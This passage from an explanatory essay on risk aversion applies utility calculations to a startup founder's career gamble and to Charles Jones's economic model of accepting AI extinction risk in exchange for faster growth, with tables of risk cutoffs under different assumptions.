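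Altruistic founders also need something to live on, and may do less good over a lifetime if they bankrupt themselves at 30. A more serious problem is that the calculation includes only the $200,000 as the cost of failure. A venture that cheats its customers or ships something dangerous can do far more damage than that, mostly to other people. Someone who cares about the total good should count those losses in full, so altruism justifies taking more risk with one's own income but not with other people's money or safety.

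### When the stake is life

Risk aversion matters even more when people could lose their lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considers a society that can use AI to make consumption grow by 10% a year, but risks human extinction each year it does so.

Judging by the value that American policy puts on a life, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. Society should therefore keep using the AI as long as

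yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth,

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. At a risk of 1% a year, the left side is 6%, which is less than 10%, so the AI is worth using. At 2% it is 12%, so society should not start. Jones made up both risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

As people get richer, they value each year of life more relative to further growth. With a 1% risk, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, and γ determines how soon that happens.

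| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption grows to | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

A second version of the model has a one-time extinction risk when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for different benefits.

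| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives of 200 years | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a γ of 2, infinite consumption justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth does, for the same reason that the person who has $500,000 would refuse the bet however large the prize. On Jones's scale, where death has a utility of 0, a year of life today has a utility of 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. If the economy would otherwise never grow, that gain would justify a risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary growth would deliver half of the gain anyway, after discounting for the wait, so the cutoff is one in 14, or 7.1%.

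Longer lives justify much more risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones's results here depend on the assumption that mortality would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would eventually extend lives too, people would gain less from AI and should accept less risk.

Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the cutoff. When Jones discounts future lives less, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%, because so many future people would live longer. A policy based on a number that changes this much with one assumption would be hard to defend.

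### Counting everyone who bears the risk

A founder who gambles $200,000 mostly risks their own money, while a company that accepts a chance of human extinction risks everyone's life. Hall and Woodward infer that startups attract people with low risk aversion and plenty of savings. Those traits are useful in a founder, but they make founders unrepresentative of other people.

People would disagree about AI even if they all had a γ of 2. For 10% growth, Jones's formula implies that the average American should accept an extinction risk of up to 1.7% a year. Someone with half the average consumption should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice the average up to 0.8%. The poor have more to gain from growth, so considering everyone's interests does not always favour caution.

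But Jones's calculation assumes that everyone shares the benefits and the danger equally, which is why the size of the population cancels out. If half of humanity got infinite consumption and the rest got only the ordinary 2% growth, the rest would have nothing to gain and should accept no risk. Even for a planner who cared about everyone equally, the cutoff for a γ of 2 would fall from 7.1% to about 3.7%.

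Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the cutoffs. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while safety research reduces the risk than to proceed now or never. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an EA Forum post that extends the model, finds in its corrected version of August 2025 that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

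### How to check an intuition about a gamble

People can check their reaction to a long shot without knowing their exact γ by restating the odds as frequencies. "A 12% chance of $5 million" draws attention to the money. If 100 founders took the same deal, 88 of them would give up four years of higher pay and get nothing, and it is easier to imagine being one of the 88.

It also helps to decide how much one can afford to lose before thinking about the prize. For someone with $500,000 and logarithmic utility, these odds justify giving up at most about $138,000, or a little under three years of the $50,000 pay cut. Saltmere's founder could plan to quit by then, though leaving early would also lower the chance of success.

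Finally, a person can change one number at a time and see whether the answer changes. The table shows what the gamble is worth to the founder in each case.

| Version of the gamble | Worth at γ = 1 | Worth at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 in savings, $200,000 of lost pay, 12% chance of $5 million | −$77,000 | −$162,000 |
| Prize of $10 million | −$41,000 | −$160,000 |
| 24% chance of success | +$98,000 | −$112,000 |
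| $100,000 of lost pay | +$47,000 | −$50,000 |
| $2 million in savings | +$111,000 | −$26,000 |

Of the changes considered, doubling the $5 million prize helps the founder least at either level of risk aversion, so a founder who finds the gamble irresistible after that change is probably paying too much attention to the jackpot. An extra $25,000 a year in salary would halve the lost pay and help far more.
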